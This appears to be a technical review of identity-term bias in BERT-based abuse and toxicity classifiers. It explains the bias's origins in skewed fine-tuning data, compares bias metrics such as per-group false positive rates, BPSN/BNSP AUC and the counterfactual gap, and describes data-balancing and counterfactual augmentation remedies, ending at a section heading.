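# Reducing Identity-Term Bias in BERT-Based Moderation Models: Counterfactual Augmentation, Regularisation and Masking

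## Why moderation models treat identity words as signs of abuse

Websites that host comments and posts use automatic classifiers to find abuse, which they then remove or send to a human moderator. Many of these classifiers build on BERT, a language model that Google researchers released in 2018, or on close relatives such as RoBERTa, which has the same design but was trained on more text. In these classifiers, an identity term (a word that names a social group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "woman") can shift a text's score whatever the rest of the text says. This well-documented fault is called identity-term bias, and its most familiar form is flagging harmless text as abuse.

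Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, trained a BERT model to detect hate speech and ran it on a sentence from the New York Times, which said that for many people in Africa "the most threatening kind of ethnic hatred is black against black". The model labelled the sentence as hate. It gave the same label to a post from the social network Gab that ranked black people below every other race. Both texts contain the word "black", but only the post is hateful. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, reported that an earlier model gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. That model was a convolutional network, an older and simpler design than BERT, so the cause cannot lie in BERT's architecture alone.

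### How a BERT classifier scores a text

BERT first splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 entries, keeping common words whole and breaking rare ones into fragments (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). It adds a special classification token, CLS, at the front. Each token then gets a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in the standard "base" size. This vector is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position, and one for which of two input sentences it belongs to.

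These vectors pass through twelve layers, and in each layer every token's vector takes in information from all the others. The mechanism is self-attention, from *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer design:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The layer transforms each token's current vector in three different ways to produce a query, a key and a value. The matrices Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values for the whole text. The product QKᵀ compares each token's query with every token's key, and dividing by √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of entries in a key vector, keeps the results from growing too large. The softmax function then turns each row of comparisons into positive weights that add up to one, and the token's new vector is the average of the values under those weights. Through this process, "Africans" and "hatred" can change the vector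 for "black", and all three words can change the vector for the classification token.

After the last layer only the classification token's vector matters. A linear layer multiplies it by a small matrix of weights and produces one raw score, or logit, for each label. With two labels, abusive and harmless, the probability depends only on the difference z between the two raw scores, so it is convenient to treat z as the logit of the text:

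p(abusive) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88 and a logit of −2 gives 0.12. The platform chooses a threshold above which it acts.

The weights come from two rounds of training. In pretraining, Devlin and colleagues hid 15 per cent of the tokens in English Wikipedia and a large collection of books, about 3.3 billion words in total, and trained the model to predict them. Fine-tuning adds the linear layer and trains the model further on labelled examples of one task, adjusting all 110 million weights to lower a loss function, which measures how wrong the predictions are. Here the loss on one text is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so it is 0.11 if that probability was 0.9 and 2.30 if it was 0.1. Because the loss depends only on this probability, two models that give the correct label for an abusive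 comment the same probability have the same loss, even if one relies on the insult in the comment and the other on the word "gay".

### Where the association comes from

Which cue the model gives weight to therefore depends on the training data, and abusive text is hard to collect. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 3 per cent of tweets are abusive. A random sample of 10,000 tweets would therefore contain about 10 to 300 abusive ones, and most of the annotation budget would be spent on the rest. None of the six datasets they examined was a purely random sample. Some of the datasets' creators started with a random sample and added text that was more likely to be abusive, such as comments by users whom moderators had blocked for personal attacks. Others searched for keywords or picked pages on topics that attract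 abuse.

The second approach heavily skews the data. One widely used Twitter dataset has so many sexist tweets about women as football commentators that a classifier trained on it flagged 70 per cent of a new sample of tweets mentioning football or sport. The researchers read these and judged at most 5 per cent to be abusive. The classifier was FastText, which is much simpler than BERT. The same happens with identity terms. In another of the six datasets, almost 80 per cent of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts.

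Collecting posts from a hostile forum has a similar effect, even when they are sampled at random, because people there mostly mention minorities to attack them. Kennedy and colleagues fitted a simple word-count classifier to posts from Gab and drew up a list of 25 group names from its most heavily weighted words. The choice of source may even matter more than the sampling method. In their survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) describe a later replication of the Wiegand study that reached this conclusion after applying both sampling strategies to one body of text. They also point out that annotators' social and political views can lead them to label a harmless mention of a group as "toxic".

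Most experiments on the problem use one or more of five datasets:

- The Wikipedia comments are about 130,000 posts from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles, with human labels for toxicity.
- Civil Comments, from Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, is a large set of online comments in which crowd workers also marked the identities mentioned.
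- The Gab Hate Corpus holds 27,655 posts from Gab, a network with a large far-right following; about 8 per cent of the training posts count as hate.
- The Stormfront set consists of sentences from the white supremacist forum of that name, about 13 per cent of them hateful.
- The Founta set, which takes its name from its first author, has roughly 100,000 tweets with the labels hateful, abusive, spam or normal.

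### The arithmetic of a skewed dataset

A small table shows how the skew produces a score. The counts are invented, but the proportions for both words match those Dixon and colleagues measured in the Wikipedia comments, where "gay" appeared in 3 per cent of toxic comments and 0.5 per cent of all comments.

| | Abusive | Harmless | Total | Share abusive | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments with "gay" | 30 | 20 | 50 | 60% | 2.58 |
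| Comments with "black" | 7 | 53 | 60 | 12% | 0.22 |
| All comments | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 10% | – |

The last column is pointwise mutual information (PMI), a common measure of how strongly a word goes with a label. It compares how often the two occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

PMI(word, abusive) = log₂ [ P(word, abusive) / (P(word) × P(abusive)) ]

For "gay", the PMI is log₂ [0.003 / (0.005 × 0.1)] = log₂ 6, or about 2.58, which means the word is six times as frequent in abusive comments as it is overall. A PMI of zero would mean no association. Wiegand and colleagues used PMI to compare datasets. The words with the highest PMI are swear words and insults in the Founta tweets, but "commentator", "comedian" and "football" in the football-heavy dataset.

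A classifier that can use only the presence or absence of "gay" minimises its loss on the 50 comments containing the word by giving each a 0.6 probability of abuse, which is a logit of 0.41. When it has no information about a comment, the best probability is 0.1, a logit of −2.20. The word therefore adds 2.6 to the logit, enough to push a comment over a threshold of 0.5, so all 20 harmless comments that mention "gay" become false positives. "Black" has almost the same number of mentions but barely changes the score.

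BERT can use context, so it need not treat identity words as signs of abuse. But Dixon and colleagues argue that even models able to capture context overgeneralise when they have too little data, because no error signal then forces them to distinguish between different uses of a word. If 10,000 training comments contain only 20 harmless mentions of an identity word, getting all 20 wrong adds little to the training loss.

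The same network shows different degrees of bias after training on different data, as we would expect if this account is right. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-base separately on two sets of tweets and tested both versions with *HATECHECK*, a suite of short test sentences. It includes neutral statements like "I live with two Muslims", each naming one of seven groups. The version trained on the Founta tweets classified 58.7 per cent of these statements correctly, compared with 20.6 per cent for the other version, whose training tweets came from a search using a seed list of swear words and slurs (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, 2021).

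Models can also be too lenient towards abuse of some groups. In *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024) filled each of 333 HateCheck sentence templates with seven group names in turn, so that only the name varied. They tested a BERT model further trained on posts from banned Reddit communities, a RoBERTa detector, Google's Perspective service and Meta's Llama Guard 3. All four scored sentences higher for gay people, black people and Muslims, and lower for women and disabled people. The RoBERTa detector had the largest shift, 33.9 points for black people, although its makers had trained it to reduce bias. On a separate set of more natural sentences, it detected 97 per cent of the hate against Muslims but only 25 per cent of the hate against women. The problem has not gone away, and the experiments in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) still measure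 bias by race, gender and religion in BERT and RoBERTa classifiers.

### What pretraining adds

A model also brings associations from its pretraining text to fine-tuning. In *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024) pretrained BERT from scratch in four sizes, on Wikipedia, a web crawl, or both. When asked to complete sentences about some fifty identity groups, the web-trained models produced the most negative completions, which frequently included words such as "stupid" and "sick". After fine-tuning for toxicity, however, the pattern of false positive rates (the share of harmless texts that a model flags) was much the same whatever the pretraining text. Larger models had lower rates, and the rates for "gay", "queer" and "homosexual" were consistently higher than those for the other terms.

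Ali and colleagues attribute these outliers to the fine-tuning data, where the three words probably occur more often in toxic sentences. That explanation does not quite fit their set-up, because they fine-tuned on the synthetic sentences of Dixon and colleagues, who had inserted the identity terms into shared templates and made half of the resulting sentences toxic. An effect left over from pretraining is hard to rule out. Their finding on model size may not generalise, since *Your fairness may vary* (2021) compared more than a dozen fine-tuned models and found no consistent relation between size and fairness. The outcome depended on the combination of model, task and dataset.

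Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) provide the most direct evidence in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the Wikipedia comments and measured how negatively the pretrained model completed sentences about each identity, and how often each identity appeared in toxic comments in the fine-tuning data. They used a regression to relate both measures to the false positive rate. A 10 per cent increase in the prevalence of toxic mentions went with a 6.3 per cent rise in false positives, while a large increase (one standard deviation) in negative associations from pretraining went with a 3.7 per cent rise. Skipping pretraining lowered the typical bias slightly but left the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", in place. This comparison is rough because the model without pretraining was far less accurate (67 against 94 per cent).

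So most of the bias comes from the fine-tuning data. Pretraining still matters, and it can make the data harder to fix. Steed and colleagues found that simple changes to how often identity terms occur in the fine-tuning set had little effect on a pretrained model. Changing the starting model has had some success. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reduced bias in one round of fine-tuning and found that part of the benefit carried over to hate speech and toxicity classifiers built on the resulting model. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) found that dropping toxic sentences from a small language model's pretraining text significantly lowered its measured bias, while dropping as many non-toxic sentences did not produce the same reduction. But that study measured bias in the language model itself, and whether a moderation classifier would inherit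 the improvement is an open question.

### Identity terms, slurs and swear words

Several kinds of words trigger these models, including identity words such as "gay", and the choice of remedy depends on the kind. Zhou and colleagues sorted trigger words into three groups and measured each in the Founta tweets, counting both hateful and abusive tweets as toxic. The false positive rates are for a RoBERTa-large classifier with no remedy applied.

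| Kind of word | Correlation with the toxic label | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive identity terms ("gay", "female", "Muslim") | 0.04 | 10.2% |
| Slurs, including reclaimed ones | 0.26 | 85.7% |
| Swear words with no link to a group | 0.67 | 64.7% |

The figure for slurs equals six out of seven and did not vary across three training runs, so it was probably calculated from only a handful of harmless tweets. The ordering of the correlations is more reliable. It makes sense because a descriptive identity term is not evidence of abuse on its own, while a slur usually is unless members of the group have reclaimed it, and a swear word may only express irritation. The boundaries between these categories are unclear. For example, Zhou and colleagues class "queer" as a reclaimed slur, whereas Dixon and colleagues list it as an ordinary identity term.

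Pushing a word's influence towards zero suits "Muslim", but doing the same to a slur discards useful evidence of abuse. The two BERT models in HateCheck already detected only 60 and 41 per cent of hateful sentences with slurs, and they misclassified most reclaimed uses as hateful. Changing how a model treats one group of words can also worsen its handling of another. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model to rely less on swear words, its false positive rate fell from 65 to 44 per cent on tweets with swear words but rose from 10 to 14 per cent on tweets with descriptive identity terms.

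### Why the word cannot simply go

A moderation model should not ignore identity terms, even purely descriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues define hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one. Their test suite includes the harmless sentence "I really can't stand cauliflower", which becomes hate speech if "cauliflower" is replaced with "immigrants". A model that ignores the identity term cannot tell the two sentences apart.

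Kennedy and colleagues deleted their 25 identity words from the Gab posts before training and testing BERT. False alarms on news articles fell sharply, but the share of hateful posts that the model caught also fell, from 67 to 60 per cent. Results varied a good deal between training runs, and on the Stormfront sentences the overall loss was under one point, so the size of the loss depends on the data. As they removed more of the identity words from a word-count classifier, its false alarms also declined and its hate detection got worse.

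A moderation model needs to weight an identity term according to its context, and fine-tuned BERT models have done this poorly even in simple contexts. Both of Röttger and colleagues' models misclassified almost nine in ten HateCheck sentences like "No Muslim deserves to die".

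## How identity-term bias is measured

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of identity-term bias because comments about any one group make up a small part of a test set. In the Civil Comments data of Borkan and colleagues, 450,000 comments have identity labels, and 10,997 of these are labelled "homosexual". A model could misclassify all 10,997 and lose only 2.4 percentage points of accuracy on the labelled comments. Researchers have therefore devised separate measures of bias, which often give conflicting results for the same model.

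### Error rates at a threshold

The simplest measure is the false positive rate, computed separately for each group g:

FPR(g) = flagged harmless texts about g / all harmless texts about g

The false positive rate corresponds closely to what users experience, but a model can score perfectly on it by flagging almost nothing. SiftNinja, a commercial moderation tool that Röttger and colleagues tested in January 2021, correctly passed every neutral or positive sentence about the seven groups in HateCheck but caught only 9 per cent of the hateful sentences. The false positive rate is therefore informative only alongside the true positive rate (TPR), the share of abusive texts that the model catches.

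To summarise many identity terms in one number, Dixon and colleagues added up how far each term's false positive rate lies from the rate on the whole test set:

FPED = Σᵢ |FPR − FPR(i)|

FPED stands for false positive equality difference, and FNED is the same sum for the false negative rate, the share of abusive texts that the model misses. Both sums ignore the direction of the error, so a term that the model treats too leniently counts the same as one it treats too harshly. They also grow with the number of identity terms, which makes values from lists of different lengths hard to compare.

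Other researchers start from equalised odds, the requirement that the true and false positive rates be the same for every group. There are several ways to measure how far a model falls short. *Your fairness may vary* compares texts that mention a group with all other texts and takes the larger of the two differences:

EO(g) = max( |TPR(g) − TPR(rest)|, |FPR(g) − FPR(rest)| )

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, averaged the absolute difference in true positive rate over every pair of identity terms, and did the same for the true negative rate (one minus the false positive rate). *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* sums each group's distance from the average across groups, Σ |m(g) − m̄|, where m is accuracy, the false positive rate or the false negative rate.

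A model that is equally bad for every group scores zero on all these gaps, even if it flags half of all harmless comments. The result also depends on how broadly the researcher defines the groups. In *Your fairness may vary*, a BERT model had an equalised-odds gap of 0.18 for comments that mention any religion, but the gap was 0.20 for Muslims and 0.06 for Jews. Every error rate also depends on the threshold, which a platform may set differently from the researcher.

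### Ranking scores

Ranking scores avoid the choice of threshold. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen abusive text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one:

AUC = correctly ordered abusive–harmless pairs / all abusive–harmless pairs

A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is what random scores would give. Borkan and colleagues adapted this metric to measure bias by restricting which texts are compared. They call texts that do not mention a given group the "background". "Positive" means abusive.

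| Measure | Abusive texts from | Harmless texts from | What a low value indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | the group | the group | Poor separation of abuse from harmless text about the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | the background | the group | Harmless texts about the group score too high, so false positives are likely |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | the group | the background | Abusive texts about the group score too low, so missed abuse is likely |

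Suppose three abusive background texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and three harmless texts containing "gay" score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The abusive text at 0.9 ranks above all three harmless texts, while those at 0.7 and 0.6 each rank above two. That makes 7 correct orderings out of 9, a BPSN AUC of 0.78. Both errors involve the harmless text at 0.8, and changing the threshold can't fix them. A threshold of 0.6 or lower catches all three abusive texts but also flags this harmless one, while a threshold just above 0.8 leaves it unflagged but misses the abusive texts at 0.7 and 0.6.

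Now let the three harmless texts score 0.58, 0.55 and 0.52 instead. All nine pairs are in the right order and the BPSN AUC is a perfect 1.0, yet a platform with a threshold of 0.5 would flag all three. To detect such shifts, Borkan and colleagues proposed the average equality gap, which compares texts with the same label. For harmless texts it is:

AEG = P(harmless text about the group outscores harmless background text) − 0.5

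For harmless texts, the average equality gap is 0 if neither texts about the group nor other texts tend to score higher, and 0.5 if texts about the group always do. On template sentences with the word "gay", an early version of Google's Perspective classifier had a BPSN AUC of 0.57. A later version, which Google had trained to reduce bias, reached 0.84, but the average equality gap barely changed, from 0.48 to 0.47. Harmless sentences with "gay" were now less likely to outscore abusive sentences without the word, but they still scored higher than nearly all other harmless sentences.

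Researchers often average these scores over all identity terms, which can erase the difference between BPSN and BNSP. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) tested BERT on template sentences in which each term appears equally often in hateful and harmless contexts. The two averages were identical or almost identical in nearly every comparison. If every sentence contains one listed term, and each term has the same number of sentences, the background for one term consists of sentences about the others. Both averages are then calculated from the same pairs, each comparing a hateful sentence about one term with a harmless sentence about another. Only the scores for single terms can show whether the model flags sentences about a term too often or too rarely.

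Some older papers report pinned AUC, which is the AUC on a mixture of texts about a group and an equal number drawn from the whole test set. Its inventors have since advised against it. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues removed half of the harmless sentences containing "gay" from a test set without changing the model. The pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, although the model was no fairer.

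### Calibration within each group

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot show whether a score of 0.85 means the same thing for every group. Expected calibration error (ECE) tests this. The researcher sorts the texts about a group into bins by predicted probability of abuse, and in each bin compares the average prediction with the share of texts that really are abusive:

ECE(g) = Σ_b (n_b / n_g) × |share abusive in bin b − mean prediction in bin b|

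Here n_b is the number of texts in the bin and n_g is the number about the group. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, computed this error with 15 bins for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, after fine-tuning on Civil Comments. The error was 0.013 overall but ranged from 0.039 for comments about women to 0.144 for those about Jewish people. Reweighting the training data widened the gaps between the groups and the background.

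Some of this disparity is probably noise. Calibration error cannot be negative, so chance deviations in different bins add up instead of cancelling out. If 0.5 is exactly the right prediction for a bin of ten texts, the observed share of abuse will still differ from 0.5 by about 0.12 on average, compared with about 0.013 for a bin of 1,000. Surana had 18,217 background comments but only 83 about Jewish people, and across the eight groups the error rises almost steadily as the groups get smaller. Even a true calibration error of zero would not prove that a model is useful, because a model that gives every comment the average rate of abuse is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish between comments.

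### The counterfactual gap

None of these measures isolates the effect of the identity term, because comments about different groups also differ in their other words. The counterfactual gap does so by swapping the term and leaving the rest of the text alone. If f(x) is the probability of abuse that the model gives to text x, the gap for that text, as Garg and colleagues define it, is:

CF gap(x) = average over swapped copies x′ of |f(x) − f(x′)|

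A dataset's gap is the average gap across all texts that contain a listed term. The baseline convolutional network gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity probability of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" 0.02, a difference of 0.96.

A small gap shows that a model scores the two versions consistently, but not that the scores are accurate. Another of their models gave both sentences a score of 0.61, so it would have flagged both at a threshold of 0.5. The measure also assumes that the two versions deserve the same score, which is wrong for asymmetric counterfactuals such as "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". Garg and colleagues argued that such pairs are rarer among harmless texts and reported the gap for harmless texts separately. They also restricted the test to texts of at most ten tokens, since swaps in short texts are more likely to make sense. The gap therefore does not measure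 how a model would behave on longer comments.

Small changes to the formula can change the measured bias. The individual unfairness score in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* averages the scores of the swapped copies before taking the difference from the original, so differences in opposite directions can cancel out. If a text scores 0.5 and its two swapped copies score 0.2 and 0.8, the counterfactual gap is 0.3 but individual unfairness is zero.

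Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, apply the same idea to errors instead of scores. For each template t, let e(t,g) be 1 if the model misclassifies the version about group g and 0 otherwise. The excess error of the group is:

Δ(g) = average over templates of [ e(t,g) − average of e(t,h) over the other groups h ]

Unlike the counterfactual gap, this measure can be positive or negative, and it can be computed separately for hateful and harmless sentences. Wang and Song used it on four large language models that classified HateCheck sentences. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless text) above 0.95, but one of them, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups.

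### Passing one test and failing another

Garg and colleagues point out that a model can satisfy equalised odds and completely fail the counterfactual test, or the reverse. Suppose, for example, that ten harmless comments are about Muslims and ten are about Christians. All ten comments about Muslims contain the word "mosque", and none of those about Christians do. Four of the comments about Muslims and one of those about Christians use the word "attack" to report an attack on a place of worship.

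Suppose that all abusive comments contain an insult, and that two models both score any comment with an insult 0.9, so their true positive rates are equal. Model A also gives 0.9 to comments that contain "attack", while Model B gives 0.9 to comments that contain "Muslim" without "mosque". Both models score every other comment 0.1.

| | FPR, Muslims | FPR, Christians | Counterfactual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
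| Model A | 40% | 10% | 0 |
| Model B | 0% | 0% | 0.4 |

Model A ignores identity terms, so swapping them does not change its scores, but it flags harmless comments about Muslims four times as often because of the subjects they discuss. Model B makes no errors on these comments. However, its score rises by 0.8 when "Christian" is changed to "Muslim" in a comment without "mosque". This happens in half of the comments, so the average gap is 0.4. Model B will wrongly flag the first harmless comment about Muslims that does not mention a mosque.

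By a strict definition only Model B has identity-term bias, though Muslim users would have good reason to complain about Model A. Wang and Song found the same divergence in a real model, GLM-5.3-Flash, which flagged 10.4 per cent of harmless HateCheck sentences about black people and at most 3.6 per cent of those about any other group. On identically worded sentences the gap fell to 3.6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Eight of the 13 false positives used reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. Disagreement between measures also makes it harder to choose a remedy, because no method tested on BERT in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* improved every measure.

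### Template sentences and HateCheck

Counterfactual tests need sentences that differ only in the identity term, and templates produce these easily. The template set of Dixon and colleagues has about 77,000 sentences with 50 identity terms. The labels are reliable by construction, but the sentences are much less varied than one would expect in a set this large.

In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded five templates from a later version of this set into 43 variants with the same meaning. For example, "[name] is a [adjective] [identity]" became "[name] can be described as a [adjective] [identity]". The rewording lowered FPED from 7.69 to 5.78 and raised FNED from 1.22 to 2.77 for a RoBERTa-base model fine-tuned on the Wikipedia comments. One template accounted for 72,000 of the roughly 76,000 original sentences, so its wording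 largely determined the result.

HateCheck covers more kinds of language. Röttger and colleagues reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 staff members of 16 organisations that work on online hate, then wrote 29 functional tests, each for one ability. Eighteen contain hateful sentences, including threats, slurs and disguised spellings. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", which resembles "I hate immigrants". Five annotators checked every sentence. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers removed the sentence and all others from the same template, which left 3,728 sentences. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the approach to ten languages, but leaves out reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of them.

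Röttger and colleagues caution that a good result shows only that a model lacks a particular weakness. The individual tests are also small. The 126 neutral identity statements include only 18 per group, so one misclassified statement raises a group's false positive rate by almost 6 percentage points.

### Why templates can flatter a remedy

Many remedies use an identity list during training, and researchers often fill their test templates from the same list. A good result may then only mean that the model has learned to treat those particular words alike. To check for this, Garg and colleagues trained on 35 terms and held back others. Counterfactual logit pairing, a penalty on the difference between the logits of a text and its swapped copy, cut the counterfactual gap on harmless comments from 0.140 to 0.007 for the training terms, but only from 0.091 to 0.084 for the held-out terms. These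 models were convolutional networks. BERT has shown a similar weakness, although a pretrained model might be expected to generalise better because it already represents related words similarly. Attanasio and colleagues tested a remedy that lowers the importance of listed identity words. It raised BERT's average subgroup AUC on English misogyny templates from 71 to 78 per cent, but with terms missing from the list the score was 69 per cent, below that of untreated BERT.

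Reporting only an average across templates can also hide new errors. Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, fine-tuned a Dutch BERT model on swapped copies of posts that contained any of 85 group terms. They then put the same terms into 34 short templates, such as "hug [term]" and "destroy [term]". The counterfactual gap fell from 0.36 to between 0.001 and 0.011 on harmless templates but rose from 0.11 to between 0.20 and 0.32 on toxic ones, depending on how they generated the copies. The average of the two gaps still fell, even though the model had become less consistent in detecting abuse.

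### Natural text, small groups and random seeds

For Civil Comments, Borkan and colleagues asked crowd workers questions such as which genders a comment refers to, so the labels also cover phrases like "same-sex marriage" that a word list would miss. Both versions of the Perspective classifier had lower AUCs on these natural comments than on templates, and the AUCs varied more between groups, though broadly the same identities had the worst results. The drawbacks are that the labels depend on the annotators' judgement and that comments about different groups differ in content. For example, about 28 per cent of comments labelled "homosexual" are toxic, against 8 per cent of all comments.

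Some groups also appear in few test comments. Surana's test set of 20,000 comments included 146 about black people and 129 about gay or lesbian people, and left out groups with fewer than 50. If a model's real false positive rate is 10 per cent, its measured rate on 100 harmless comments can easily fall anywhere from 4 to 16 per cent by chance. On a sample of this size, a remedy that lowers the rate by a few points cannot be distinguished from luck.

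The random seed used in training also affects measured bias, because it determines the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the new classification layers. In *Your fairness may vary*, changing only the seed moved the equalised-odds gap of DeBERTa-large, a later relative of BERT, between 0.11 and 0.30 for posts about religion, while balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80. Those results came from HateXplain, a fairly small set of posts from Twitter and Gab. On the much larger Civil Comments data, the tested models' gaps varied by up to 0.05, which is still as large as many of the improvements that papers report. Surana's confidence intervals come from resampling the test comments 1,000 times, so they account for variation in the test sample but not in training. Measuring the effect of the seed requires training both the original and the treated model several times.

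## Training on swapped identity terms

Most identity-term bias comes from the fine-tuning data, so the most direct remedy is to change that data. Researchers can add harmless text that mentions the affected groups, or copy existing comments and replace the identity term in each copy. They can also use the copies in the loss function to penalise the model when it scores a comment and its copy differently. These methods do not change BERT's architecture, but nearly all need a list of identity terms in advance.

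### Adding harmless text

Dixon and colleagues balanced the Wikipedia comments by adding harmless text for the terms with the most skewed use. Suppose a term appears in A abusive and H harmless comments, and a share p of the whole dataset is abusive. The number of harmless texts to add is then:

N = A(1 − p) / p − H

The invented dataset in the first section had 30 abusive and 20 harmless comments with "gay", and 10 per cent of all its comments were abusive. That gives N = 30 × 0.9 / 0.1 − 20 = 250. With 250 harmless comments added, 30 of the 300 comments with the word are abusive, about the same share as in the rest of the data, so the word on its own no longer helps a classifier predict abuse. "Black", with 7 abusive and 53 harmless comments, needs only 10 more harmless comments.

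Dixon and colleagues balanced each term separately within groups of comments of similar length. Toxic comments tend to be short, so if all the new text had been long, the model could have kept treating short comments with "gay" as toxic. Harmless comments with these words were scarce, so the team took sentences from Wikipedia articles and assumed they were harmless. A check of 1,000 found that 99.5 per cent were. The researchers needed to add only 4,620 examples to a training set of 127,820 comments.

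A control model received 4,620 random pieces of Wikipedia text instead. Balancing lowered the false positive equality difference from 74.1 to 52.9, while the control's rose to 77.7, so the improvement came from the identity terms in the new text and not from its quantity. These figures are probably totals over ten training runs, because the sum for one model with about 50 terms cannot exceed 50. If so, a term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points on average before balancing and 11 afterwards. Balancing barely changed the AUC on ordinary comments, which went from 0.960 to 0.959, but more than two thirds of the disparity remained.

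These were convolutional networks, and Steed and colleagues saw little effect from such changes in RoBERTa. Sahoo, Gupta and Bhattacharyya (2022), in *Detecting Unintended Social Bias in Toxic Language Datasets*, had more success with BERT and a much larger addition of training data. They started with 5,409 online comments that crowd workers had marked as attacks on an identity, 80 per cent of which their own annotators judged to express a social bias. The BERT model they trained on this set also labelled "Quran is a holy book" and a sentence about black holes as biased. They then added 7,219 counter-narratives (factual, non-hostile replies to hate speech), all labelled neutral. The new model classified both sentences as neutral and still classified "Muslims are invaders" as biased.

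Subgroup AUC rose from 0.82 to 0.96 for Muslims, from 0.48 to 0.86 for black people and from 0.47 to 0.91 for Jewish people. The last two gains are less impressive because the untreated model did no better than chance for these groups, so extra data of almost any kind might have helped. Sahoo and colleagues had no control like Dixon's to rule this out. If their 12 per cent test sample was typical of the whole set, it also contained only about eight neutral comments about Jewish people.

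*Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) starts from the cases that a classifier gets wrong and uses a diffusion model to generate the missing examples, which have the same identity attribute but the opposite label. This lowered the false positive rate on comments that mention black people and narrowed the gap with other comments. It reduced accuracy less than oversampling or reweighting the existing data did, but still had notable trade-offs in performance.

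### Swapping the term and keeping the label

Counterfactual augmentation needs no new text. It works as follows:

1. Search each training text for terms on the identity list.
2. Replace each term with another one, chosen at random or from the same category (one religion for another, for example).
3. Give the copy the label of the original.
4. Add the copies to the training set and fine-tune the classifier on the result.

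"Some people are gay", with the label harmless, produces "Some people are straight", also harmless. "I hate gay people" produces "I hate straight people", which keeps the label abusive. (Edits that reverse the label, such as changing "hate" to "love", are a separate method with its own section.)

Swapping has a different effect from balancing. Suppose that the invented dataset also has 50 comments with "straight", of which 2 are abusive, and that the researcher swaps the two words in all 100 comments and adds the copies:

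| | Abusive | Harmless | Share abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments with "gay", before | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Comments with "straight", before | 2 | 48 | 4% |
| Comments with either word, after | 32 | 68 | 32% |

Both words now have the same association with abuse, equal to the average of their old rates rather than the dataset's overall rate of 10 per cent. The association has become weaker for "gay" and much stronger for "straight". Balancing brings every word to the overall rate but never shows the model two versions of the same sentence. This may be why the two methods do well on different measures. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, for instance, swapping left BERT with far lower individual unfairness by race than balancing did.

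### Penalising the difference between two versions

In augmentation the loss function treats the original and its copy as two unrelated examples, and nothing in it refers to the difference between their scores. Counterfactual logit pairing adds a term that does. Garg and colleagues adapted it from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to fool a classifier. If J is the ordinary classification loss, f(x) the predicted probability, y the correct label and g(x) the logit, the model minimises:

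Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|

For each text x that contains a listed term, the training program draws one swapped copy x′ at random. The researcher sets λ, which determines how much consistency counts relative to accuracy.

The baseline network assigns a toxicity probability of 0.98 to "Some people are gay" and 0.02 to "Some people are straight". The corresponding logits, 3.89 and −3.89, differ by 7.78. The penalty for this pair is 0.39 at λ = 0.05, 7.78 at λ = 1 and 38.9 at λ = 5. The classification loss on the harmless first sentence is 3.9, so at λ = 5 the penalty is about ten times as large.

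The penalty is zero whenever the two scores match, whether both are 0.98 or both are 0.02. Only the classification loss, over all the training data, pulls the shared score towards the right level. Because the penalty uses logits, it also acts on differences that would never change a decision. For example, probabilities of 0.02 and 0.002 differ by 0.018, but their logits differ by 2.3.

### The results of Garg and colleagues

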